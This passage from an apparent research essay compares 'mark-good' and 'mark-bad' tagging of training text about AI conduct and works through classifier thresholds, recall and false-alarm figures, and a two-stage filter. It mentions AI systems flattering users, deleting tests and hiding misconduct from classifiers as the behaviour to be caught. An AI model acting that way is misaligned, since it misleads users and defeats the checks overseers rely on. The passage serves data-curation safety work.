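Exemplary text is rare, so a mark-good developer will probably have a language model write most of it. If that model has a subtle fault, such as telling users what they want to hear, the fault can appear in almost every tagged text. Contamination for that fault would then be close to 100% instead of 1%, and a person with the same blind spot wouldn't notice it. Under mark-bad, the untagged text comes from thousands of writers, so one writer's fault has little influence on the default.

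The reply is strong when the pool has a single source, but a developer can weaken it by using several models and human writers. A developer who writes the stories also knows what each AI system in them did and knew, so a false confession can't get into the pool just because it looks sincere. The developer has no similar check for misconduct that a mark-bad classifier misses in other people's text. Missed misconduct therefore seems the worse problem when sorting web text, while mark-good seems to have the worse problem with synthetic text from one source. This comparison rests on argument, because none of the experiments described here tested either kind of systematic error in labelling AI conduct.

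### Setting the threshold

For a strict good tag, the developer should set the threshold high and leave doubtful text untagged. The main drawback is a smaller pool of tagged text, so the developer should stop raising the threshold when the pool no longer covers the range of situations the model will face, especially routine work, which is the least likely to get a high score from a classifier. Beyond that point, reading the highest-scoring texts by hand is more useful than raising the threshold further, because convincing imitations of good conduct would collect among them.

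For a bad tag, the developer should set the threshold low and tag any doubtful text. In the 1,000-text example, suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 90% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%. The developer then tags 99 misbehaving texts and 270 acceptable ones. Only one of the 631 untagged texts shows misbehaviour, so the rate among untagged texts falls from 1.2% to 0.16%. Among tagged texts, the rate falls from 67% to 27%, which weakens the switch further and makes the tag a poorer explanation of the bad text.

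The 270 acceptable texts limit how far the threshold can be lowered. They most resemble misbehaviour, so they probably include many of the stories in which an AI system faces a temptation and resists it. For example, a threshold low enough to catch every deleted test could also leave no untagged examples of an honest report about one. Before lowering the threshold, the developer should check that enough of these stories would stay untagged, and perhaps write more of them.

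When misbehaviour is rare, one threshold can't give both a clean default and a meaningful tag, but a developer can use two. In the corpus of 100,000 texts, the first classifier flags 5,085. Suppose a slower, more accurate classifier then checks only the flagged texts, catches 95% of the misbehaving ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the others. It confirms about 86 misbehaving texts and 50 acceptable ones, so 63% of the texts it confirms show misbehaviour, compared with 1.8% of those the first classifier flagged. The developer tags the confirmed texts and keeps the other 4,950 or so flagged texts out of the default by removing them or by masking the loss on them, as Wang and colleagues did with possibly toxic sentences.

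This loses about 5% of the corpus and does not catch the ten misbehaving texts that the first classifier missed. To find those, the developer would need a classifier that makes different mistakes, or people to read a sample of the untagged texts, paying extra attention to situations where misconduct would be easy to hide.
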